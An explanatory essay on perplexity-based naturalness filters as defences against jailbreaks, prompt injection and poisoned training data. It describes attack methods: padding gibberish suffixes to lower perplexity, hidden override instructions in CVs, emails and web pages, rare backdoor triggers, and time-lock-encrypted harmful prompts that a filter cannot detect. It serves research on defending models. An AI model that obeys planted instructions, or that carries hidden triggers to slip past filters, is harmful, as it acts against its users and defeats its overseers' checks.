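# Whether natural-looking input is the right target for prompt-level safety defences

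## What a naturalness test checks, and what else a defence can check

Companies train the large language models behind chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. This training does not always work, so developers often add defences around the model. One simple defence rejects any prompt that does not look like ordinary text. It targets attacks in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, since the resulting string is often gibberish. But people can also write harmful requests in readable English, and researchers disagree about whether a defence should test for naturalness at all. A defence could instead judge what the prompt asks for, what the sender wants to achieve, or what the model answers.

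### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give a user help that its developer trained it to refuse. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the word similarly, for an attack by the system's main user that aims to get round restrictions on the model's output. The attacker usually disguises a plain harmful request. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, represents this as transforming a prompt that the model would refuse into a different prompt with the same aim. The disguise might be a role-play, a translation into a less common language, or a run of odd characters at the end of the question.

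In prompt injection, a third party plants text in material that a model will process for someone else, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will act against its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides an instruction in a CV to ignore earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and notes that the victim is often the user. The recruiter's own prompt is harmless, so a check on that prompt alone would miss the attack.

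### From prompt to answer

Suppose a customer asks a hardware shop's chatbot, "How do you pick a pin-tumbler lock?", the common type of front-door lock. Software can inspect the question before the model receives it, and block or rewrite it. A naturalness test usually runs at this stage.

The software then combines the question with the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt) and perhaps with documents it has looked up, such as a product page with customer reviews. Planted text would enter at this point. *Guardrail Types*, part of the manual for NVIDIA's library of safety checks, describes one type of check for retrieved documents and another for the commands a model sends to other software, such as an order form. Checks on the user's input and on the final output are the most common.

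Next, the model produces its answer piece by piece. Its training largely determines whether it refuses, but a monitor can also examine the model's internal computations, or the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, lists both among the places where a company can intervene. An output filter can examine the finished answer and withhold it. Afterwards, the company can use its logs to find and suspend an account whose requests form a worrying pattern.

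These checks can run in parallel. *DoubtProbe* (2026) describes a system that sends the prompt to the model and the defence at the same time, and releases nothing until the defence has decided. Another survey with the same short title, *SoK* (2025), sorts jailbreak defences into six families, and only two of them work by detection, one in the prompt and one in the answer. The other four change the prompt, the model's training, its internal state during a run, or how it produces its answer.

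### Perplexity

Most naturalness tests rest on a score called perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a given language model. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, introduce the idea with the words "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A likely next word is "blue", "green" or "clear", and "refrigerator" is a very unlikely one. Perplexity condenses all the probabilities along a text into one number. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the formula as

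$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right]$$

Here *t* is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) is the probability the model gave to token *i* after processing all the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, flips the sign and then undoes the logarithm.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, their natural logarithms are −1.61, −2.30, −0.69 and −2.30. These average about −1.73, so the perplexity is exp(1.73), or about 5.6. We can also multiply the four probabilities to get 0.001, then take the fourth root of its reciprocal, 1,000. A perplexity of 5.6 means that the text was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 5.6 equally likely tokens. In a text this short, one unlikely token can raise the perplexity a lot. If the last probability were 0.0001 instead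 of 0.1, the perplexity would be about 32.

In a longer text, the average can hide a strange passage. Suppose a prompt opens with 30 ordinary tokens whose perplexity is 20 and ends with 10 tokens of gibberish whose perplexity is 1,000. The average log-perplexity over all 40 tokens is (30 × 2.996 + 10 × 6.908) / 40, or about 3.97, so the perplexity of the whole prompt is about 53. With another 100 ordinary tokens in front, it drops to about 26. An attacker could therefore lower the prompt's perplexity by adding ordinary text and leaving the gibberish unchanged.

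Windowed perplexity deals with this by scoring short stretches separately and using the highest score. A 10-token window over the end of the same prompt has a perplexity of 1,000, however much text comes before it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, cut each prompt into consecutive chunks of 10 tokens. If a cut splits the gibberish so that five of its tokens land in one chunk and five in the next, alongside ordinary words, each chunk scores only about 141. A 10-token rolling window avoids this because it moves one token at a time, so at some point it covers all the gibberish. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, use a rolling window of eight tokens.

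Short windows also have a drawback, because a single rare word raises their perplexity more. Suppose one token, perhaps an unusual surname, has a probability of one in a million and the ordinary tokens around it have a perplexity of 20. A 10-token window that contains it has a perplexity of about 59, and a 40-token prompt that contains it has a perplexity of about 26. A windowed filter therefore needs a higher perplexity limit than a whole-prompt filter to avoid flagging surnames.

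### From a score to a filter

A designer turns a perplexity score into a filter by picking a threshold. The system accepts prompts that score below it and flags the rest. The threshold depends on what the designer wants to let through, and researchers have chosen it in quite different ways.

Jain and colleagues set their cut-off at the score of the most surprising prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain words, so every request in that collection passes the filter. The filter is meant to catch the gibberish that an attacker adds to such a request, and the model still has to refuse the plain request. Alon and Kamfonas looked for the single cut-off that best separated attacks from ordinary prompts, penalising missed attacks more than false alarms, and arrived at a value near 1,000. The ready-made filter in NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* has a default of 1,845.65, the second-lowest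 score among 50 prompts with optimised strings, so it catches 49 of the 50. Boreiko and colleagues used innocent text to set theirs at 38,276, which lets 99.9% of natural text through.

These numbers aren't directly comparable because they come from different windows and different scoring models. Alon and Kamfonas computed perplexity with GPT-2, an older and fairly small language model, and NVIDIA uses a larger version of GPT-2. Jain and colleagues used the model that the filter was protecting.

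Boreiko and colleagues used counts of neighbouring token pairs in about a trillion tokens of text instead of a neural network. The probability of "lock" after "door" is the number of times "door lock" occurs divided by the number of times "door" occurs. If "door" occurred 1,000 times and "door lock" 50 times, the probability would be 0.05. The method adds one to every pair's count, because a pair that never occurred would otherwise have a probability of zero and make the perplexity infinite. The resulting lookup table takes little compute to run, gives the same score whatever model it protects, and lets anyone find the exact pair that pushed a prompt over the limit. Boreiko and colleagues also point out that inputs can be crafted to fool a neural scorer.

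The table, however, takes account of only one preceding token, so a text can consist of common pairs and still make no sense. Jurafsky and Martin print a sentence generated at random by a model that uses slightly more context, built from three-word sequences in Jane Austen. It includes the words "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". Each short sequence could come from a novel, but the whole is nonsense. A neural model, whose predictions depend on all the preceding text, is more likely to give such a sentence a high score. On natural text, Boreiko and colleagues found that their counts correlate well with the scores of a neural model, Llama 2.

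Either way, the score measures distance from a particular body of text. For GPT-2, that text is web pages that people had filtered for quality. For the table of pairs, it is a mixture of web pages, books, Reddit threads, scientific papers and computer code. A message that is natural among pharmacists or chess players may be far from both. NVIDIA also warns that its filter is meant for English and will raise more false alarms on other languages and on code.

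A low perplexity score does not show that a person would write the text. Alon and Kamfonas scored some prompts that ended in twenty exclamation marks separated by spaces, a placeholder from which the attack program starts its search. These prompts scored below 18, lower than much normal prose, because after a few exclamation marks the next one is easy to predict. Perplexity measures predictability, which only roughly matches what people mean by natural.

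A defence can flag a prompt without refusing it. Jain and colleagues suggest passing suspicious prompts to another defence, such as a program that paraphrases them, or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

### Four things a defence can test

The customer's question about locks is useful for comparing defences because an honest answer could serve good and bad ends. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of models that refuse to help people evade unjust rules, offers a test for such dual-use knowledge: whether someone could use the dangerous part of a helpful answer to do harm in a completely different setting. Its examples include ways of defeating locks.

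A test of form looks at a prompt's wording and ignores its subject. "How do you pick a pin-tumbler lock?" is short, grammatical English and would probably pass a perplexity filter. Naturalness is only one property of form. A list of forbidden phrases also tests form, and David C advises caution about such lists because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. One of NVIDIA's checks works in the opposite direction from a naturalness test. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so it flags long, predictable text.

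A defence can also check what a request means by using a meaning-based guard, a classifier that judges what a text is about or asks for, whatever the wording. Such a guard would flag the lock question if its policy broadly prohibits defeating physical security, but not if the policy covers only serious violence. The hard part is judging the request rather than reacting to alarming words. *XSTest* (2023) tests this by pairing safe prompts, such as one about how to "kill a process" (stop a computer program), with dangerous ones that use similar words, as *CourtGuard* (2026) describes. A model fails the test if it refuses a safe request, for example by suggesting ways to decorate a piñata when asked how to smash one.

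An **intent-based defence** tries to infer what the sender wants to achieve. An apprentice locksmith, a novelist and a burglar could all type the same sentence about locks, so the defence needs other evidence, such as earlier messages, account history or proof of identity. Longer records are especially useful because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, a user can split a harmful task into steps that look harmless one by one. *CourtGuard* also uses the word "intent" for the difference between the paired prompts in *XSTest*, but there it means what the words ask for, which belongs under meaning, rather than the sender's purpose.

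**The content of the answer.** An output-based defence judges or shapes what the model produces, so it can treat two answers to the same question differently. Few filters would block a general explanation of how springs and pins hold a lock shut, but a filter might withhold instructions for opening one named model of lock without leaving marks. The 2025 *SoK* also mentions methods in which a model reconstructs the prompt from the response and checks that prompt. An output filter has the advantage of judging the text that could do the harm, but it runs only after the system has used computing power to write an answer.

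The four tests give different results when the sender or the wording changes. A test of form may reject a harmless question from a hobbyist who pastes in a note full of part numbers and abbreviations, yet accept a burglar's question in plain English. A meaning-based guard treats the burglar and the novelist alike because their words are alike, so it must refuse both or help both. A test of intent could separate them if it had good evidence, but a claim to be writing a novel is weak evidence because anyone can make it.

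Prompt injection fits this scheme less neatly. The line hidden in the CV is ordinary English, approving a candidate is not a dangerous subject, the recruiter means no harm, and "approve" is a routine answer for the system. The problem is that the CV should contain only data but also contains an instruction. Several of the approaches that David C lists are meant to teach the model to distinguish instructions from data, or to mark for it where the data begins and ends.

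### How researchers measure success

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the harmful result. *DoubtProbe* explains that an attempt against a defended system must get past the check on the prompt and still keep enough of its harmful aim to draw an unsafe answer. If 20 out of 100 attempts pass the check and half of those draw an unsafe answer, the success rate is 10%.

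To measure how often an attack works, researchers must decide which answers count as successes. The 2026 *SoK* compares the answer with the attacker's original plain request, since the disguised prompt may look nothing like it. Researchers commonly use another language model to make the comparison, and these judges vary in accuracy. Boreiko and colleagues tested six of them on 2,000 answers that two team members had labelled by hand. The most accurate judge agreed with the human labels 92% of the time but still missed 18% of the real successes, and the weakest missed 52%. Two papers can therefore report different success rates for the same attack just because they used different judges.

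The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that a defence flags. Even a low rate can produce more false flags than correct ones, because nearly all prompts are harmless. If a service received a million prompts a day, 1,000 of them attacks, a filter that caught 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 900 attacks and 9,990 harmless prompts, so more than nine in ten flags would be mistaken.

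Both rates depend on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they may change. The most demanding case is an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. Jain and colleagues simulated one by changing the quantity that the automated search tries to minimise, from L_target, which is low when the model complies, to

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}$$

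where L_ppl is low when the string has low perplexity. With α at 0 the search pursues compliance alone, and as α rises it gives more weight to getting past the filter. Boreiko and colleagues took a more direct route with most of their attacks and threw away every candidate string that the filter would reject.

The two groups also disagree about how much to assume an attacker knows. Boreiko and colleagues allow full access to the model to find a lower bound on its safety. Jain and colleagues consider that too strict a test for many real systems, whose owners keep the model and its filters secret, and would rather limit how much computation the attacker can use. They consider a filter useful if it makes attacks require far more computation, even if a patient attacker would eventually get through.

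### The question in dispute

A naturalness requirement is attractive because it takes little computation and doesn't restrict which subjects people can ask about, such as locks or medicines. Boreiko and colleagues think providers could make their systems considerably safer by controlling perplexity, with little effect on ordinary users. Jain and colleagues call perplexity filtering heavy-handed on its own but potentially valuable as part of a larger system.

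The objection is that harm and oddity are different properties. Alon and Kamfonas examined 79 handwritten jailbreaks and found that they scored much like regular text. On this view, a defender would do better to spend the same effort checking the prompt's meaning, the user's intent or the model's answer, even though each of those checks can misjudge a simple question about a lock. The disagreement is partly about how many attacks a naturalness test stops that the other defences would miss, and how many innocent people it turns away, both of which experiments can measure. It is also about which attackers a defender should plan for.

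## Which attackers a naturalness requirement restricts

A naturalness requirement restricts only attackers who would otherwise have sent unnatural text. It may force an attacker who depends on a string of gibberish to start again, but it doesn't affect one who was already going to write plain English. Researchers had much the same argument about images, and then about text classifiers, before chatbots.

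### A rule from image recognition

The habit of requiring attacks to look normal goes back to an experiment by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. They very slightly changed the pixels of photographs that a neural network had classified correctly. The network gave the new pictures different labels, though people could hardly tell them from the originals. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that this finding was interesting because it showed how differently people and networks process images, and that the experiment was not motivated by security.

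Later researchers turned it into a standard test. Given an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for

$$\delta_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here δ is the change to the pixels, L is high when the model is wrong, and ε caps the size of the change. The cap makes scoring easy because a tiny change can't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. The correct label stays the same, so nobody has to look at the altered picture. Ian Goodfellow, who helped design the test and also criticises it in the 2018 paper, meant it as a toy problem. By 2018, well over fifty papers on defences had followed these rules, and many presented their results as improvements in security.

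Text researchers copied the rule, although it fits text badly. A reader can see any change to a word, while one slightly darker pixel goes unnoticed. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) therefore asked for changes that go unnoticed and also preserve grammar and meaning. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates attacks that are hard to see, such as a swapped letter, from attacks that preserve meaning, such as a synonym. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still called imperceptibility necessary. Asking people whether they notice a change is slow and expensive, so researchers used automatic measures such as perplexity instead.

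### What attackers need

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no convincing example. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers don't mind odd cropping. A spammer can write any email that still carries the advertisement. Looking normal matters more when a person is watching, as when a banned visitor has to get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard. Even then, the visitor only needs to look like some ordinary person.

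They also ask whether an attacker would bother making subtle changes to an input. A popular example in this research is a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it, but an attacker could much more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, make a similar case for text. Someone who posts abuse on a social network wants to get past the automatic moderator and still have readers understand the insult. Neither aim requires the post to look untouched. Chen and colleagues therefore treat fooling the detector, keeping the meaning and using few attempts as more important than fluency and small changes.

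The researchers wrote a simple program that imitates the crude tricks of real users, such as breaking up words and adding irrelevant cheerful words. Against a detector of computer-generated reviews, it succeeded 97.2% of the time with about 37 attempts per text. BERT-Attack, an established method that swaps in plausible words, succeeded 94.6% of the time but needed about 401 attempts. Against spam detectors, the simple program succeeded at most 6.5% of the time. Human raters also judged whether altered abusive posts kept their original message, and the simple program scored 1.98 out of 2 while BERT-Attack scored 0.35.

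Chen and colleagues were surprised that the crude program's texts scored as more fluent by perplexity than those of its rivals, even though they contained more grammatical errors. They suspect that language models are trained on so much informal online writing that mangled posts get low perplexity scores. A perplexity filter may therefore miss some of the text that a human reader would find oddest.

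Chen and colleagues accept that spam and fake news get a better response when they read naturally, because they have to persuade people. A jailbreak doesn't have to persuade a person. Jain and colleagues remark that people don't check the inputs to language models, so an attacker gains little by making an attack invisible. The attacker can add as much strange text as the model's maximum input length allows.

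This criticism targets the assumption that attackers write naturally, but a filter can make that assumption true. Boreiko and colleagues note that perplexity filters have in effect made fluency a condition that attacks must meet. The criticism shows that most attackers have no reason of their own to write naturally, but filters could still be useful. It doesn't establish how much harder an attack becomes when a defender requires natural writing.

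### Users who type or paste a jailbreak

A user who wants forbidden help usually starts with a sentence in ordinary language, such as a question about defeating a particular lock. The requirement restricts this user little, because they have no special wording to preserve. They can rephrase the question, put it inside a story or split it into parts, as long as the answer is still useful. Alon and Kamfonas found that handwritten jailbreaks already score much like regular text. The user does lose ciphers, strange encodings and heavy misspelling, which matters if one of those is the only trick that works on a particular model.

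The requirement has more effect on a user who pastes an optimised string. As Jain and colleagues explain, an attacker can search for the string on an open model, which anyone can download, and then use it against a model available only through a company's service, such as ChatGPT. One person with the right skills and hardware can therefore supply everyone else. The search that Jain and colleagues studied used 513,000 model evaluations, which is a lot for one jailbreak but would be about five per person if 100,000 people copied the string.

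A filter that rejects the string stops all of those people from using it, and most of them could not repeat the search. Whoever runs the search has to find a string that also passes the filter. Jain and colleagues found this difficult, although Boreiko and colleagues later managed it with stronger attacks. People who only want to misuse an open model don't need the string, because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

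Someone who pastes a jailbreak from a forum may not need an unreadable string either, since they can paste a readable one if the same forum has it. The requirement hinders them only while readable jailbreaks are harder to find or work less well.

### Instructions planted in web pages and emails

In prompt injection, the attacker wants a model to follow an instruction, and people normally write instructions in ordinary language. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to deal with overnight emails. One email contains false information that leads the agent to look up the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. This attack doesn't require gibberish. OpenAI says in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people with plausible messages.

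Planted text faces a kind of naturalness test when the user can see it. A sentence in a recipe that tells an AI system to forward someone's emails is good English, so a perplexity filter would probably accept it, but a reader who noticed it would be suspicious. The attacker can avoid this suspicion by hiding the text. Fortune (2025) describes commands in web page text that people can't see but an agent still reads. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, including visibility. It also describes attacks that spread the harmful instruction across several sources, so that the agent puts it together while doing its task. Each part could then look harmless as well as natural.

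A filter would have to check the web pages and emails themselves, which could mean checking a lot of text to catch few attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) found planted instructions on 11,700 pages in a search of 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 100,000. Ordinary web pages also contain product codes, menus and lists of names, which may score as badly on naturalness as an optimised string.

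### Text that a person will also read

Some attackers have to get past a person as well as a model. A phishing email must get through the spam filter and then fool the recipient. A recruiter may read a CV after the model has scored it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, argue that naturalness matters for systems like these, because a person will reject text that looks computer-made even if the model accepts it.

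In one study, 378 people read a mixture of untouched reviews and reviews that nine attack programs had altered by replacing words. They identified 60.3% of the altered reviews as computer-altered. The replacements also damaged the message. People correctly labelled 88.78% of the untouched reviews as positive or negative, but only 71.86% of the altered ones. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) reported an earlier, smaller test in which judges also told real sentences from altered ones 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

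These results seem to contradict Chen and colleagues because the two groups have different readers in mind. Someone who posts abuse doesn't care if the reader notices a misspelling, but the sender of a phishing email does, because the reader is the victim.

So an attacker whose text will be read by a human may be much less likely to succeed if the text looks unnatural, but that is true with or without a filter. A filter helps mainly by sparing the reader some work. The experiments also tested programs that swap words in somebody else's review. An attacker who writes a message from scratch, or has a language model write it, has no original to damage and can easily produce natural text.

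### Poisoned data and rare triggers

An attacker can tamper with a model's training data instead of attacking the finished model. They might add examples in which an unusual phrase comes before a harmful answer, hoping the model will learn to give harmful answers when that phrase appears and behave normally otherwise. The phrase, called a trigger, has to be rare enough that nobody uses it by accident during testing.

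A string of nonsense is rare, and a naturalness filter on prompts could catch it. But a trigger can be rare without being nonsense. By definition, a text of *t* tokens with perplexity *P* has a probability of $P^{-t}$, so an exact 10-token sentence with a perplexity of 20, which is ordinary prose, has a probability of 1/20¹⁰, or about one in 10 trillion. The requirement therefore removes one convenient type of trigger but leaves an enormous supply of others to an attacker who avoids stock phrases.

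An attacker can also poison a collection of documents that a model consults. The trigger may then be a user's innocent question, which causes the system to look up the poisoned document. *The Devil is in the Context* adds that an attacker who poisons a trusted source may escape restrictions that apply only to untrusted text. For example, if a company runs its naturalness filter only on outside material, the filter would not check a poisoned document in the company's own files.

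### Failures without an attacker

Sometimes a model gives a harmful answer to a person who asked an innocent question. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any system that makes errors will sometimes fail on ordinary, unaltered inputs. A naturalness requirement can't prevent these failures, because the person has already written naturally, and it can only add false alarms.

Such failures have become harder to find as models have improved, but automated searches still find many. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, each in response to a single prompt. Some appeared in only 1% of responses to the prompt. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searched for whole categories of everyday questions that lead models to break any of 12 principles of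 conduct, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour. Questions about future technology were far more likely to draw claims of AI supremacy when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list.

Rare failures matter because companies serve so many people. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can seem safe in a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If a failure occurs once in 10 million requests, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 0.1% chance of finding it, but a service that handles a billion requests would fail about 100 times.

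This gives testers a reason to prefer natural prompts even though attackers don't need them. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, borrow a method from work on self-driving cars, where engineers look for the crashes that are most likely to happen and not just for any crash. They train one language model to continue a Reddit conversation in a way that leads a second model to write something unsafe. The first model's reward is

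$$R=\alpha\,U(s')+\zeta\,U(a,s')+\gamma\,\frac{\log p(a\mid s)}{\text{len}(a)}$$

where *s* is the conversation so far, *a* is the text that the first model adds and *s′* is the second model's reply. U is an unsafety score from a safety classifier, applied to the reply alone and then to the two together. The last term is the logarithm of the added text's perplexity, multiplied by −γ. If γ is 0.1, text with a perplexity of 1,000 earns about 0.39 less than text with a perplexity of 20. Since each unsafety term runs only from 0 to 1, that is a substantial penalty, and the search moves towards failures that ordinary conversation might reach.

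With this method, Hardy and colleagues got four small models to produce unsafe text in 22% to 75.8% of cases, starting from harmless conversations. The models had not been through safety training, so the figures don't describe commercial chatbots. Another limitation is that "likely" means likely according to the model under test, which is only a proxy for what people type.

A low-perplexity search still doesn't show how often a failure will happen. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that searches for failures concentrate on the prompts that cause them, and so don't measure how common those prompts are. A failure rate is meaningful only for a stated population of prompts. For accidental failures, the relevant population is the prompts real users send.

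### Blocking and testing

A naturalness requirement can therefore be used to block inputs, which limits what users can send to a model, or to guide testing, which limits which failures developers look for. A good reason for one use may not justify the other. When Hardy and colleagues find a harmful exchange that could easily arise in normal conversation, a perplexity filter would let it through, so developers have to fix it by another method, such as further training.

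Researchers haven't always kept the two uses apart. Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, reward their search program for realism to get coherent prompts. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) requires natural prompts because simple filters can easily stop unnatural ones. That requirement makes sense for testing a system that has such a filter, but on a system without one, it would make testers miss attacks that work. Boreiko and colleagues say that human testers have already missed many successful automated attacks, often unnatural ones.

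A mistake also affects different people in each use. An overly strict blocking rule stops innocent users from getting an answer. When testers apply too strict a rule, they skip some attacks, and nobody notices until an attacker finds one.

### Whether the requirement raises the cost of an attack

The best argument for blocking unnatural text is that it stops attacks that a program can generate in bulk, that work on several models and that need no skill to use. A defence can be worthwhile even if a determined expert can get past it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that companies use malware detectors despite assuming that a motivated attacker can fool them, because many attackers are unsophisticated or have little to gain. A naturalness requirement would also push the remaining attackers towards readable language, which a human moderator can understand and a meaning-based guard is designed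 to judge.

But an attacker will switch to the cheapest method that still works. Suppose a gibberish attack costs $c_g$ in money, time and skill, and an equally effective fluent one costs $c_f$. Without a filter, the attacker chooses the cheaper of the two. If the filter stops all gibberish, the attacker has to pay $c_f$, so the filter adds

$$\max(0,\;c_f-c_g)$$

to the cost of an attack. It adds nothing if fluent attacks are already as cheap, however much computing power went into the gibberish.

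Fluent attacks can be automated too. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained language models to write readable prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour, and reached a 100% success rate on part of a standard set of harmful requests. Training such a model takes work, but it can then produce new prompts without a fresh search for each one. Pasting a readable jailbreak also takes no more skill than pasting gibberish.

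Boreiko and colleagues warn that a filter that relies on a large neural network may make the protected model look robust only because it slows every step of the attacker's search. A faster search would remove the protection. Jain and colleagues count the extra computing time as protection, but on its own it is a poor long-term defence because computing gets cheaper. A naturalness requirement is most clearly useful against people who copy strings and can't make their own, and even then its value depends on how easily they can get a fluent replacement.

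| Who sends or plants the text | What the text has to do | What writing naturally costs them | What a naturalness filter adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who wants forbidden help | Draw out a useful answer | Little: they lose ciphers, odd encodings and heavy misspelling | Little |
| A user who pastes an optimised string | Draw out a useful answer without skill or effort | A lot, unless they can copy a readable jailbreak instead | It can disable one string for everyone who copied it |
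| A third party who plants instructions | Make the model act against its user | Little: instructions are normally ordinary prose | Little, and only if it checks web pages and emails |
| An attacker whose text a person also reads | Get past the model and the reader | Little if they write from scratch, a lot if they rely on altered text | Little, since the reader may already reject odd text |
| Someone who poisons data with a rare trigger | Stay unnoticed until the trigger appears | Little: an exact ordinary sentence is rare enough | It can catch nonsense triggers in prompts |
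| An ordinary user who meets a failure by accident | Nothing: there is no attack | Nothing | No protection, and some false alarms |

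## Mathematical limits on filtering prompts and answers

A naturalness filter adds little protection against people who already write in ordinary language. A better filter might catch them, and cryptographers and computer scientists have studied whether any filter could. Their theorems cover many kinds of filter, including naturalness tests.

### Prompts that a faster filter cannot distinguish

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no filter much faster than the model can block all harmful prompts. They begin with a source of innocent prompts, such as a program that imitates ordinary users. The filter has to accept nearly everything from this source, because otherwise it could stop every attack by rejecting every prompt. If the innocent prompts are varied enough, there is a source of harmful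 prompts, and a model that obeys them, for which no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Any filter that fast will therefore flag both kinds about equally often.

The model in the proof responds to benign prompts almost exactly as an ordinary model would, so normal users would hardly ever trigger the harmful behaviour. The later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that the result holds for any definition of harmful behaviour and of benign prompts.

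The proof depends on the filter having less time than the model. The harmful request is inside a time-lock puzzle, which Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) compares to a box that nobody can open until a set time has passed. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter has to accept or reject the prompt sooner than that.

### Time-lock puzzles

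Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known puzzle of this type in 1996. Its solution is

$$s=r^{2^t}\bmod n$$

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers, *r* is a random starting number, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. To find *s*, you square *r*, keep the remainder, square that, and so on, *t* times in all.

Suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so *n* is 77, and we square the number 2 ten times. The remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut because they know the primes. They divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ or 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), which is 60, and keep the remainder, 4. Then they calculate 2⁴, which is also 16. In a real puzzle *n* has hundreds of digits, so nobody else can find the primes in a reasonable time, and *t* can be as large as the maker likes.

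Running a thousand fast filters in parallel wouldn't help a defender solve the puzzle, because each squaring depends on the result of the previous one.

Nobody has proved that outsiders have no shortcut. Ball and colleagues rely on the fact that cryptographers have not found one in decades. A large quantum computer would break the 1996 puzzle, but researchers have since designed others based on a problem that may resist quantum computers.

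### Hidden information in ordinary wording

The harmful prompts also have to look innocent. Suppose someone writing an email has eight equally natural ways to continue at each of ten points. Each choice can encode three binary digits, so ten choices can encode 30, enough to pick out one of about a billion messages. One writer might choose by rolling an eight-sided die, and another might let an encrypted message determine the choices. A well-encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, so a reader who lacked it couldn't tell which writer had produced an email. Both writers' emails would have normal grammar, subject and perplexity.

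Perplexity can be used to estimate how much information a text could hide. At a perplexity of 20, each token can carry about 4.3 bits on average, the base-2 logarithm of 20. If the scoring model accurately describes the writer, a 100-token prompt can hide about 430 bits. A source that only ever produced 50 different prompts, all equally likely, could hide fewer than six bits in each, which is why Ball and colleagues require the innocent prompts to be varied.

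Even a perfect naturalness test therefore could not establish that a prompt is harmless. A test that used the exact probability of an ordinary user writing each text would still score the harmful prompts in the proof like innocent ones, because the innocent source could have produced them too. A guard that judged prompts by their meaning would do no better, because a harmful prompt might read as a normal request for a poem, and an ordinary model would write one. The prompt causes harm only when it reaches a model that looks for the hidden request.

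A filter could also rewrite prompts, for example by paraphrasing them, as Jain and colleagues suggest. Ball and colleagues extend their result to some of these filters by linking them to watermarks, which are hidden marks that let a company recognise text from its own model. If a watermark survives a certain kind of edit, a hidden signal can survive a filter that makes only edits of that kind. But no known watermark survives every edit, so the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that rewrites prompts more thoroughly.

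### Answers whose harm is hard to recognise

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters that receive both the prompt and the answer. For any model with sufficiently varied answers, there is a second model of similar speed and a measure of harm by which its answers are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. Unlike the previous theorem, this one also covers filters that run for longer than the model.

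In exchange, they assume that the harm is very hard to recognise. Their measure of harm represents what eventually happens when someone uses the answer, and working that out can take far more computation than the filter or the model can do. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics.

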